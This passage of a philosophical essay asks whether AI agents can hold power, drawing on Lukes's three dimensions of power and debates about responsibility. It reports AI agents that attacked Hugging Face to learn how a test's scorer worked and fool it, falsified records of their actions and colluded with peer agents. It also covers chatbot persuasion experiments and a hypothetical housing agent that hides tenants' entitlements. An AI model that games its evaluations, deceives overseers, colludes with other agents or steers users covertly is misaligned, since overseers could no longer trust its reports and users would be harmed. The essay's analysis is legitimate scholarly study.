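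One reply is that the whole system can understand Chinese even if neither the man nor the rule book does. List quotes Dennett's remark that a human being consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. Mindless parts can therefore make up something with a mind, but this doesn't show that the parts of a language model do, and no experiment on the housing agent's recommendations would settle the question.

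### Whether the goals belong to a character

Another objection, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that language models have no stable aims of their own and so don't really intend anything. They learn by continuing text that people have written, which is full of characters who want things. A model told to act as a housing adviser produces what an adviser would write, and the same model will play a rude waiter if the instruction changes. On this view, its goals belong to the character, just as the desire for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor playing him. Ward and colleagues cite a related warning by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan against saying that AI systems believe, know or intend things.

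The comparison with acting works best when the performance has no effects outside the play. If the actor playing Hamlet used a real sword, waited for his moment and tried again after missing, we couldn't explain the death by saying that only Hamlet wanted it. The housing agent plays an adviser, but it uses a real database and can look for another command when one fails, and tenants receive or lose money as a result. Something must be selecting these actions for their results, even if the model learned to do so by imitating people.

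The fact that an AI agent gets its goal from an instruction doesn't settle whether it has intentions either. A civil servant may take all her official goals from a minister and pursue different ones after an election, but she still intends to carry out each policy. A goal needs to be stable mainly while someone is acting on it, so a person whose goals change every day can still have intentions.

The objection is stronger when small changes make a model drop its goal halfway through a task. If an irrelevant phrase in a tenant's letter could make the housing agent stop settling her claim and write her a poem instead, then perhaps it was never aiming at a settlement. How often this happens is a factual question, and the answer may differ between systems. Agents that worked for days are useful evidence because they had a long time in which to drop their goals.

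### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About seven hundred of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' activity and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The records included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts.

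The investigators infer that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that, in the agents' chains of thought, this was the most common reason for joining in, and that they wanted the information to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks. But many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so METR thinks legitimate solutions mattered less to them than the scorer did.

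The evidence includes other motives. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some wanted to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer.

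The best evidence that the agents had a purpose is that they acted on a false belief. They had a way to work out the answers that would pass the test, but held back from submitting them because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. The days they spent on deception to get past a check that didn't exist can be explained by their goal of passing and their belief about the scorer, but not by what would actually have earned a pass. This is the kind of explanation Dennett had in mind, and it fits Ward and colleagues' view that intentions depend on an agent's beliefs rather than on the facts.

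One episode resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own test. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, METR notes that this agent's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

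These conclusions are tentative. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the material. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, so they could not tell a copy of an agent that it had already passed and watch whether it still took part.

A chain of thought is also text, and a sceptic may say that the motives in it belong to a character. A partial reply is that the agents apparently weren't writing their chains of thought for the scorer. They seemed uninterested in altering them, even while they worked hard to falsify records of their actions. METR's researchers are unsure why, but suggest that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their chains of thought may be part of the reason. More importantly, the chains of thought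 fit what the agents did. The agents kept trying to fool the scorer as one approach after another failed, and when one agent handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, the second continued with the same aim.

Even if hundreds of copies of a model were only playing the same conspirator, as the sceptic could still say, the conspirator's aims lasted for days and survived repeated failure, so they had the stability that the sceptic says is missing. Where these aims came from remains unclear, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover this question as well as the agents' "motives".

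### Which definitions of power current agents meet

On a thin account of intention, some current agents seem to have intentions. The evidence is better for agents that work on one task for days than for a system that sorts applications in a single step. It is always evidence that an agent intends a particular outcome, so the housing agent may intend to end a case and have no intentions about whether the tenant keeps her home.

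Functional intentions are enough for Russell's definition, since an agent that recommends settlements in order to end cases, and succeeds, produces an intended effect. They are probably enough for Wrong's too, if foreseeing an effect only means predicting it and using the prediction. The agent could also have Dowding's social power, which requires it to change people's incentives deliberately. For example, it might tell a tenant that she will get her money a week earlier if she sends her papers by Friday. If it wrote to her only because the papers might not arrive otherwise, it changed her incentives on purpose, in the thin sense.

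Barry requires the holder of power to have desires, and Weber requires it to have a will of its own. If a desire is only a representation of a state to achieve, as List proposes, an AI agent can have one. If a desire involves caring about the result in a way the agent can feel, there is no agreed evidence that any current AI agent has one. It is harder still to say whether a system has a will of its own when its designers choose most of its final goals, though we don't usually deny that a soldier has a will just because he acts on orders.

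Abizadeh's requirement that a holder of power be able to act on intentions is similarly ambiguous. On a thin account of intention, anything that controls people by choosing actions because of their likely results already has functional intentions. So two holders can't both have this control if only one of them can form intentions. The requirement would then exclude storms and lucky bystanders but not the housing agent.

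Two housing agents could make the same choices in every possible case even though only one of them is conscious. If power requires intention, and intention requires consciousness, as a demanding account holds, then only the conscious agent has power over the tenants, though their money depends on both agents in the same way. A tenant who wants to know what could stop her rent money has no reason to care which agent is handling her file. Anyone who says that only the conscious agent has power must explain what consciousness adds other than control, which both agents have equally. It might be that things can go well or badly for the conscious agent.

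## Lukes: power and interests

Lukes ties power to interests, mainly those of the people whom power affects. If things can go well or badly for one housing agent but not for its duplicate, people may owe that agent some consideration, but it doesn't necessarily have more power over the tenants than the duplicate does.

In 1974 Lukes held that A exercises power over B if A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". He wanted to distinguish power from the countless trivial ways people affect one another. He can also use interests to compare holders of power whose M is similar, such as the housing agent and the e-book chatbot, because the tenants have more to lose than the readers. He accepts that this makes every comparison of power partly a judgement about what matters in people's lives.

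Political scientists before Lukes disagreed about where to look for conflicts of interest. He sorts their answers into two "dimensions" of power and adds a third.

### Open disputes and buried complaints

Dahl and his colleagues in New Haven studied decisions on which people openly disagreed and recorded who prevailed. They took a group's interests to be the policies it supported. One of them, Nelson Polsby, thought it perverse to say that members of a social class had a common interest when they themselves disagreed. Lukes calls this approach the one-dimensional view of power. It applies to a case in which a tenant owes £2,000 and asks the city to pay all of it, but the housing agent recommends £1,200. The tenant objects twice, the agent repeats its recommendation, and she gives in.

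The second dimension of power is keeping issues off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of overlooking. They built on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". They described how the mayor and business leaders of Baltimore deflected the demands of black residents by appointing people to posts and setting up task forces. They called such moves nondecisions, meaning decisions that suppress a challenge to the values or interests of the people who make them.

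Something similar could happen in the housing office. Suppose tenants with irregular wages complain that the scheme averages their income over a year, which makes them look better off than they are in a bad month. The agent files these messages as routine questions and answers each one politely. No official reads them, so the councillor reviewing the scheme never learns that anyone objects to the rule, and the city never considers the objection.

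Bachrach and Baratz said that people could create such barriers "consciously or unconsciously", but when critics pressed them, they insisted that every nondecision is itself a decision. Lukes thinks this concedes too much to the critics. An unconscious decision looks like a contradiction, and institutions can keep issues out of politics through routines that nobody chose for that purpose. The example of the housing agent supports his view. The agent selects a folder for each message, but neither it nor anyone at the office need have decided to protect the averaging rule.

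### Changing what people want

Bachrach and Baratz also thought that if a researcher can find no grievance, open or hidden, she must presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes objects that A may have power over B by shaping what B wants. People may have no grievance because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think their position is natural or ordained by God. Lukes's third dimension of power is preventing grievances in this way, which he calls the "supreme and most insidious exercise of power".

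Imagine that a tenant with a young child asks the housing agent what she can claim. The agent replies that people in her position usually get about a third of their debt paid. This is true, but the agent doesn't mention that the scheme pays the whole debt for families with a child under five. The tenant asks for a third, gets it within a week and writes to thank the office. On a debt of £2,400, she is £1,600 worse off than she could have been, yet she has no complaint that anyone could suppress.

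The agent has changed what she thinks she is owed but not her deepest desires, since she wanted to keep her home all along. Lukes's account covers this change because it includes people's perceptions and beliefs as well as their preferences.

Her letter of thanks doesn't prove that this happened. Lukes quotes a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons people put up with arrangements that harm them. They may be resisting covertly, they may get enough in return, or they may lack the means to resist. The tenant may know she could claim more but need the money by Friday. The anthropologist James Scott thinks that dominated people are always resisting, openly or covertly, so power over what they want is extremely rare or doesn't exist. If the tenants thank the agent and then joke with one another about how low its figures are, he is right about them. Bachrach and Baratz's account is then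 enough to explain the case, because the tenants have a hidden grievance.

The case would also be different if the agent had correctly explained that the scheme allowed her only a third. Lukes is torn about whether rational persuasion is power. A causes B to think something new, but B accepts A's reasons for herself, so it seems that the reasons, rather than A, changed her mind. He sees no way to resolve this. The 1974 definition avoids the problem here, because a correct answer isn't contrary to her interests.

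### US Steel and the air in Gary

Lukes's best evidence for power without open conflict comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why many American cities took so long to treat dirty air as a political issue. He compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

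US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue for years. The company seldom intervened even after campaigners raised it. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible, pat you on the head and do nothing. "If only there had been a fight," he said, something might have come of it.

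Gary also differed from East Chicago in having a strong party organisation, so Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities as well. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties usually made it less likely to become an issue too, but they made it more likely in cities where industry had such a reputation. If that was true of Gary, US Steel was probably a bigger obstacle to raising the issue than the party was.

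Lukes says that anyone who claims to have found this kind of power has to show both that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently and how the powerful party prevented it. In Gary the first is fairly easy to show, because people would rather not be poisoned. But Lukes assumes that cleaner air would not mean losing their jobs, which is a lot to assume in a town with one main employer. A steelworker who knew all the facts might still have chosen to keep his job and put up with the pollution. Lukes later admitted that he had been wrong to treat each party as if its interests never conflicted with one another.

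Lukes places Crenson's study on the border between keeping issues off the agenda and shaping what people want. Most of its evidence seems to concern the agenda. People in Gary were silent about the smoke for a long time, but they may have hated it all along.

### Whose interests count

Lukes's 1974 definition of power mentions only the interests of those affected. US Steel had an interest in avoiding the cost of pollution controls, which helps to explain its silence. But if a program with nothing to gain from saving money had run the steelworks, and the people of Gary had breathed the same smoke and kept quiet for the same reason, the program would still have affected them in a manner contrary to their interests.

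Some of Lukes's remarks around the definition suggest that the holder needs interests as well. He describes a "latent conflict" as a contradiction between the interests of those exercising power and the real interests of those they exclude. He also says A may have influence over B, but not power, where their interests don't conflict. Bachrach and Baratz likewise define a nondecision in terms of the values or interests of whoever makes it.

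These passages fit governments and companies, which usually gain something from other people's silence. But Lukes's example of the drug company that sold a dangerous medicine without checking it suggests that the holder of power need not gain. The company had no interest in poisoning its customers, and if the deaths ruined it, its interests and theirs largely coincided. Lukes still says that it had power over them. The company may have saved money on tests, but he doesn't make his verdict depend on that. It seems enough that what A brings about is bad for B, whether or not it is good for A.

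In 2005 Lukes called his original definition a mistake. He had confused power with its exercise and overlooked people who are powerful because they can advance others' interests. He now prefers to define power as an agent's ability to produce significant effects, "specifically by furthering their own interests and/or affecting the interests of others", for better or worse. A prospector who finds gold on an empty mountain meets the first half of this definition. The housing agent can meet the second half even if it has no interests, by getting one tenant's debt paid in full or by talking another out of most of her claim.

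Lukes now treats domination as one kind of power, and he keeps a modified version of his 1974 definition as an account of it. He says domination occurs wherever power harms the interests of those subject to it and "furthers, or does not harm, the interests of the powerful". A power holder with no interests always meets the second condition, because it has none to harm. Lukes probably added "does not harm" with idle or indifferent rulers in mind, but the wording also covers software.

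The condition that power must benefit its holder may even be too strict. Lukes says we normally assume that it does, but he cites the political economist Susan Strange on how the financial power of the United States can end up harming the country itself. Similarly, a landlord who bullied his tenants until they burned the building down dominated them before the fire, even if the bullying was never in his interest.

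The Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas defined power in terms of its holder's interests. In *Political Power and Social Classes* (1968) he called it "the capacity of a social class to realize its specific objective interests". Only classes can hold power on this definition, so the housing agent can't, and neither can the mayor or any other individual. If the agent's low figures spare the city's property owners a higher tax, those owners may have the power as a class, even if none of them has heard of the agent.

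For Poulantzas, a class can have objective interests without having a mind, because its interests come from its place in the economy and not from what its members want. This account may not extend to AI agents, even though they also have a place in the economy. A class's interests matter because they affect how its members live, and it isn't clear that any of a thousand copies of the housing agent can gain or lose from their common position. Lukes himself objects that Poulantzas turns power into an effect of social structure and leaves too little room for anyone to act differently.

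### Whether an AI agent has interests

An AI agent can have a goal, in the sense of choosing actions for their results, without having a welfare. It has a welfare only if things can be good or bad for it. A chess program aims at checkmate, but few people would say that losing is bad for it.

Lukes describes three ways of understanding interests, which lead to different conclusions about the housing agent. The simplest equates interests with preferences, including those that people can't express. If a preference, like a desire in List's account, only has to represent a state to achieve, then an agent that aims to end cases has an interest in ending them.

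A second view equates interests with what people need to live any life they would find satisfactory, such as health, food and shelter. The housing agent needs electricity and access to a database, in the same sense that a car needs oil. But when we say that running out of oil is bad for a car, we mean that it's bad for the driver. The fact that something needs a resource to work doesn't show that the resource benefits it.

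On the third view, a person's interests are the parts of a good life itself, such as the long-term aims by which she shapes it and her judgements about which of her desires are worth having. An AI agent could perhaps write down such aims and follow them, but whether it would then have a life that could go well is as disputed as whether it is conscious. Some philosophers think nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. Others think getting what one wants is a benefit in itself, so they might have to say that an unconscious system with desires can benefit too.

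Even if the agent has no interests, it can affect the tenants' interests, so it can have power over them under the 1974 definition and the second half of the 2005 one. If its goals count as interests, it can also have power by furthering those goals, even when no tenant is better or worse off. Sorting ten thousand old files to finish its task, for example, might then count as power under Lukes's revised definition, provided the effect is significant.

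If the agent has a welfare, the biggest change is that others, including the office, could act against its interests, perhaps by deleting it or giving it tasks that make it suffer. The office could therefore have power over the agent in the same sense that the agent has power over the tenants. The conscious duplicate would be no more powerful than the other one but might be easier to dominate.

### The charge of paternalism

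The tenant who thanked the office thinks it served her well, but Lukes has to say that she is wrong about her own interests. Polsby objected that an analyst who can assign "real" interests to a group can dismiss any disagreement from its members as false consciousness, so no evidence could show that the analyst was wrong. Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's allies, added that when people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is false, and we have no way to tell which.

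There is also a political danger, because if A knows B's real interests better than B does, A may feel entitled to overrule B for her own good. Lukes admits that this could become "a paternalist licence for tyranny". He answers that it is up to B, not A, to identify B's interests, which she does by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. This test is counterfactual, because it depends on what B would choose if A were not influencing her.

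The test can't be run directly on whole societies, so Lukes looks for moments when power weakens. He takes the idea from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, who thought that subordinate groups adopt their rulers' view of the world in normal times but sometimes act on their own. Lukes's examples include the Czechs' reaction when the state relaxed its controls in 1968, and the Indian Untouchables who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, all of which proclaimed that people were equal. If the Untouchables had sincerely accepted their place in the caste system, it would be hard to explain why so many converted.

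Another of Lukes's examples is weaker. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India often rose by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins. Lukes takes this to show that they did not accept the hierarchy, since in theory nobody could move up. But it shows only that they rejected their own position, not that they objected to a system in which others were below them.

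The test is also limited more generally, because removing A's influence leaves B under other influences. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Lukes quotes, points out that we generally come to like the foods we ate as children, and that it would be useless to call this domination by our culture. The tenant's hopes come partly from her parents, her last landlord and the newspapers, so the test can show at most what she would want without one particular influence.

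Two influences can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the agent and the city's leaflet both say that most people get a third of their debt paid. If the office removed only one, tenants would get the figure from the other and still ask for a third, so each test would suggest that the influence removed made no difference. The office would have to remove both at once to see what tenants would have asked for without them. Lukes discusses cases of this kind and says that both parties exercise power in an "operative" sense, though neither makes a difference to the result.

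The last difficulty is that free and well-informed people sometimes choose what is bad for them. Lukes wrote in 2005 that conditions that damage your health are against your interests even if you actively seek them. That is plausible, but then B's free choice no longer settles what is in B's interests, and the charge of paternalism returns. He argues that talk of real interests, suitably refined, is not inherently paternalist. It would help to separate the claim that something is bad for a person from the claim that someone else may stop her from choosing it. A doctor can believe that smoking is against her patient's interests without thinking that she may take away his cigarettes.

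None of these problems is serious in the case of the tenant with the young child. Almost anyone who owed £2,400 and knew that the city would pay all of it would ask for the full amount, and she presumably would too.

### When people don't notice the influence

Experiments can come closer than history to the test that Lukes describes, because researchers can control who is exposed to an influence and who learns about it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements without their realising it. On a scale from 1 to 9, fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and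 four with a chatbot that talked about something other than morality.

The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of acts it had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had urged to be stricter about some act, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations did not change significantly.

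Teng and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the participants were unaware of the influence. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing, but someone could notice that a chatbot was trying to change her mind and like it just as much. A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer the same question again. The neutral conversations mixed high and low ratings, so such movements could cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

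Even if the result is sound, it doesn't show power as Lukes defined it in 1974. It shows a way to change people's views, but a student who becomes more forgiving of nepotism hasn't obviously been harmed. We also don't know what the participants would have thought if they had learned what the chatbot was doing.

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers chose a book and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book. The researchers then told readers the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of the keepers changed their minds. Among readers who had used an ordinary search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points,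 which could be due to chance.

This is a rough version of Lukes's test, and most of the readers who had kept their books passed it, in that they stood by their choice. But they had already heard the sales talk and couldn't forget it, and they couldn't go back to the catalogue and choose another book. The test would have been closer to Lukes's if they had chosen afresh from the same catalogue, without the chatbot.

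The experiment also bears on Lukes's claim that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. In one group the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions. The share of readers who noticed any bias fell to 14.6%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. Measured against the neutral chatbot, M dropped from 0.34 to 0.14, so hiding the influence made it weaker. This suggests that Lukes's claim is not a general law, but it doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of power that prevents conflict for years, and a single shopping trip contains little conflict to prevent.

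People's reactions to a warning depend on what it tells them. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled these as sponsored, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a much larger effect from pointing out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, this reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the view the chatbot was promoting from 15.3 points to 3.3. Most of the chatbot's effect therefore depended on people not recognising what it was doing, which is the kind of dependence Lukes's account would lead us to expect.

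But we can't assume that the 3.3 points reflect what people would have believed if left to themselves. A warning also influences people, and may make them reject good arguments along with bad ones. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. They also argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. Some may have been thinking more clearly and others may have just been annoyed.

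*DeliberationBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how people's views change after talking to language models with how they change in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. This is close to Lukes's suggestion that people could discover their interests through democratic participation. If a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as a fair discussion would, that is some reason to think it isn't misleading them. But a poll shows how a group's views change, and an individual might still have good reasons to reach a different view.

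The housing office could run its own test by sending a random half of new applicants to an independent adviser after they have talked to the agent, then comparing what the two halves ask for. If those who saw only the agent asked for £900 on average and those who also saw the adviser asked for £1,400, the agent's answers would be costing the average applicant about £500 of what she would otherwise claim. The adviser would have to explain the rules without urging anyone to claim, because otherwise the test would only measure the adviser's influence. A gap of this size would be good evidence that the agent affects applicants contrary to their interests, even if the agent gained nothing and nobody had planned the effect. Lukes would still ask whether anyone could have found this out earlier, because he thinks the point of locating power is to assign responsibility for its effects.

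## Whether the powerful must be answerable

If we locate power in order to assign responsibility, as Lukes thinks, it may seem pointless to locate it in something that can't be responsible for anything. This suggests an argument that AI agents have no power at all:

1. To attribute power over an outcome to someone is to attribute responsibility for that outcome.
2. AI agents can't be responsible for outcomes.
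3. So AI agents have no power.

The argument would exclude the housing agent however large its M and however firm its intentions.

The political theorist Terence Ball came close to stating the first step in 1976, when he wrote that in calling someone powerful, we assign responsibility to a human agent for bringing about, or failing to bring about, outcomes that affect other people's interests. The word "human" excludes software, but unlike Dahl's restriction to people, Ball's account offers a reason for the exclusion by linking power to responsibility.

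The sociologist C. Wright Mills contrasted power with fate. In *The Causes of World War Three* (1958), he said that an event is fate if it is beyond the control of any group small enough to identify, powerful enough to decide the matter, and able to foresee the consequences, so that others can hold its members accountable. He thought fate explained less of history as governments and corporations became more centralised, and that it was now fair to make demands on the people who ran them, including over what they left undone. Lukes quotes Mills's earlier book *The Power Elite* (1956), which describes such people's failure to make decisions as "itself an act", often with greater consequences than the decisions they do make.

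Mills's account of fate doesn't quite support the argument. It treats having enough power to decide as one condition, and being able to foresee the results, and so be accountable for them, as another. A group could therefore have the power to decide without being able to foresee the results.

Lukes ties power more closely to responsibility. *Nobody to Shoot?* is a dialogue in which he and Hayward, a political scientist, disagree about power. Hayward thinks that theorists of power should also study constraints for which nobody is responsible. Lukes returns to the example of the city where poor people can't find decent homes. He calls the landlords who discriminate, and the officials who could fix the problem but don't, "powerful because responsible".

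### What "responsible" can mean

The argument depends on which of several meanings of "responsible" we choose. When we say that a burst pipe was responsible for a flood, we mean only that it caused the flood. To blame someone, we have to think that she did wrong and had no good excuse. People who did nothing wrong can still be legally liable, as when a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist and his employer has to pay. Political accountability can reach further still. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, though he had hardly caused the invasion.

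Answerability is being able to give reasons when asked and to change in response. It doesn't imply fault, since an official who did everything right can still explain what she did.

Hayward and Lukes agree that more than one kind of responsibility matters to the study of power. They distinguish blame from political responsibility for results that many people contribute to, perhaps without any of them being at fault. Lukes adds that moral responsibility tends to look backward, while political responsibility also looks forward, because we want to influence what happens next.

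If responsibility means causing something, an AI agent can be responsible for an outcome, as a pipe can, and the second premise is false. If it means blame, many people will accept that an AI agent can't be responsible. But then power doesn't imply responsibility, because a surgeon who saves a patient has used power and deserves no blame. Lukes would say that she deserves praise, but someone with power may also do something that deserves neither praise nor blame, such as choosing which of two equally good roads to repair first.

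Legal liability is no more promising. A parliament could pass a law letting tenants sue the housing agent and requiring the office to insure it against their claims. This would make the agent liable, but it wouldn't by itself change what the agent could do to anyone's application.

The argument is most plausible if it concerns answerability. On this version, a holder of power must be the kind of thing that could answer for its conduct, but it need not have done wrong or owe anyone money.

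### Rulers who can't answer

Morriss thinks the connection between power and responsibility is essentially negative, meaning that people are excused if they lack power but aren't responsible just because they have it. A millionaire across the city has the power to pay off a tenant's debt, but few people would hold him responsible for her eviction if he has never heard of her.

This example refutes the claim that whoever has power over an outcome is responsible for it, but not the claim that they must be answerable for it, because somebody could ask the millionaire why he keeps his money, and he could reply. To refute the second claim, we need an example of a holder of power who can't answer at all.

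The two-year-old queen who screams until the court lets her keep her nurse is such a case. Suppose the nurse has a 90% chance of staying if the queen screams and a 10% chance if she doesn't. M is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the nurse has good reason to pay attention to the queen's moods.

One objection is that the power belongs to the courtiers, who choose to give way. But the screaming queen differs from Henry VI, who became king of England in 1422, before he was nine months old, and had a council govern in his name. His seal could raise an army, but his wishes made no difference to what the council did with it. He had the vehicle of power without the power, while the queen has some power of her own because the outcome depends on what she does. Answerability can't explain this difference, because neither child can answer for anything.

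Adult rulers can also be unable to respond to reasons. Charles VI of France attacked his companions while riding near Le Mans in 1392, and killed several before the others could disarm him. Later he sometimes believed that he was made of glass. When he was ill, his relatives governed and fought one another for control, so his delusions deprived him of much of his power. But he lost it because other people stopped carrying out his wishes, and he would have kept it if they had gone on obeying him.

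Imagine a king whose ministers still obey him. He becomes convinced that a loyal town is plotting against him and orders soldiers to burn its grain. He can give reasons if someone asks, but no evidence changes his mind. The townspeople have good reason to think he is powerful, and they are worse off because they can't talk him out of it. In his case, answerability would limit his power over the town.

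A defender of the argument could reply that the queen and the mad king belong to a species whose adults can normally answer for what they do. This reply would let children and madmen hold power while excluding software. But the nurse's position depends on this child's screams, and it's hard to see why other people's abilities should decide whether the child has power over her.

### Looking for someone to hold responsible

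Nearly every outcome has many interconnected causes. To explain why a tenant lost her home, we might mention the AI agent that left her application at the bottom of the queue, the official who never opened the queue, the councillors who cut the number of officials, and the landlord who wouldn't wait another week. In reply to Morriss, Lukes says that we deal with such complexity by "telling a relevant story", which picks out certain causes, and that one test of relevance is moral. On this view, we identify the powerful partly by deciding who should be held responsible.

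Lukes may well be right about why people look for power, but that doesn't make responsibility a condition of having it. A doctor who looks for tumours in order to treat them can still find one that she can't treat.

Lukes's phrase "powerful because responsible" also seems to get the explanation the wrong way round. He says that officials are responsible for the lack of decent homes, and the people queuing for them are not, because the officials could have made a difference by acting otherwise. But being able to make a difference is already a power. If the officials are responsible because they have this power, they can't have it because they are responsible. Perhaps "because" only gives our reason for calling them powerful. In that case, responsibility is a reason for looking at the officials, but something that isn't responsible could have the same power.

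Lukes's other remarks fit this reading. He says that fixing responsibility is "part of the point" of locating power, and he accepts Morriss's practical purpose, which gives a tenant reason to keep track of software as well as people. His concern with making a difference in the future also applies, since the office can change how the agent sorts applications without first deciding whether the agent deserves anything.

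A further, practical reason for refusing to say that software has power is that officials could use the claim as an excuse. An official who says that "the system decided" is treating the decision as fate, in Mills's sense, when she could have opened the file. But denying that the agent has power gives its designers an excuse too. They can say that their product only makes recommendations, even if they know that the official approves two hundred of them in an afternoon without reading any. We can avoid both excuses by asking separately what the agent can bring about and who must answer for it.

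### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and a user who ignores the instructions takes over responsibility from the maker. But a machine that learns may follow rules that its maker never wrote and its user can't inspect.

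He was writing about learning machines in general, long before language models could handle a housing application. The housing agent's model no longer learns after the city buys it, but its designers still can't foresee every recommendation it will make, so his worry applies to it too.

If Matthias is right, the claim that power implies responsibility has the strange result that an office could abolish a power over its tenants by buying software. Suppose an official chooses which applications to leave until last. She can answer for her choice, so she has power over the tenants who wait. The office then replaces her with an agent whose choices nobody can predict. The same tenants wait just as long, but nobody is responsible for the delay, so on this view nobody has power over them, even though they depend on somebody or something else's choices as much as before.

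A defender can avoid this result by denying that there is a gap in responsibility. Perhaps whoever deploys an unpredictable agent is responsible for what follows, as the owner of a dangerous dog is when it bites. This is plausible, but it leaves open what the agent itself can do, since the dog has the ability to bite even though its owner is responsible.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered a different solution in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also from 2004, by separating accountability from responsibility. They call an artificial agent accountable if it is a source of moral good or evil and is sufficiently interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It need not have a mind, and we need not blame or praise it. They proposed that people could respond to a harmful agent by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup.

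"Accountable" is a strange word for this, because nobody asks the agent for an account. But the proposal does show how we can correct a source of harm without blaming it, as a plumber does when replacing a faulty valve. Most of what the housing office needs to do about its agent is this kind of correction.

List thinks that AI systems might in principle be responsible in a fuller sense. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares them with corporations, which we already hold responsible although they aren't human. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit had earlier set out three conditions for responsibility: an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the considerations for and against each option, and control which option it takes. None of these conditions requires a biological body, so an AI system might meet them if it could recognise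 that delaying a payment might leave a family homeless, and could choose differently for that reason.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a corporation answers through its directors and lawyers, who understand the questions and may be ashamed of the answers, whereas an AI agent has to produce its own answers. List also recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers the liability to somebody else. The second option would be unnecessary if only moral agents could hold power over anything important.

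In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant doubt that knowledge and control are the real problem, because research in cognitive science suggests that people often don't know why they act and control themselves less than they think. They argue that people differ from machines in being vulnerable. An official who has to explain a refusal to a tenant in person may be embarrassed by the tenant's anger, and may lose the respect of colleagues if the explanation is bad. These pressures help to make the official more responsible. An AI agent can harm the tenant without being exposed to anything similar.

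If they are right, an answerable holder of power must have something at stake, as well as give reasons and adjust to criticism. It would then again need interests of its own. This requirement makes sense for blame, because it's hard to reproach something that can't mind. It matters less to a tribunal that wants to reopen a tenant's case, because the tribunal needs to find out what went wrong and get it put right.

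### Asking an AI agent for its reasons

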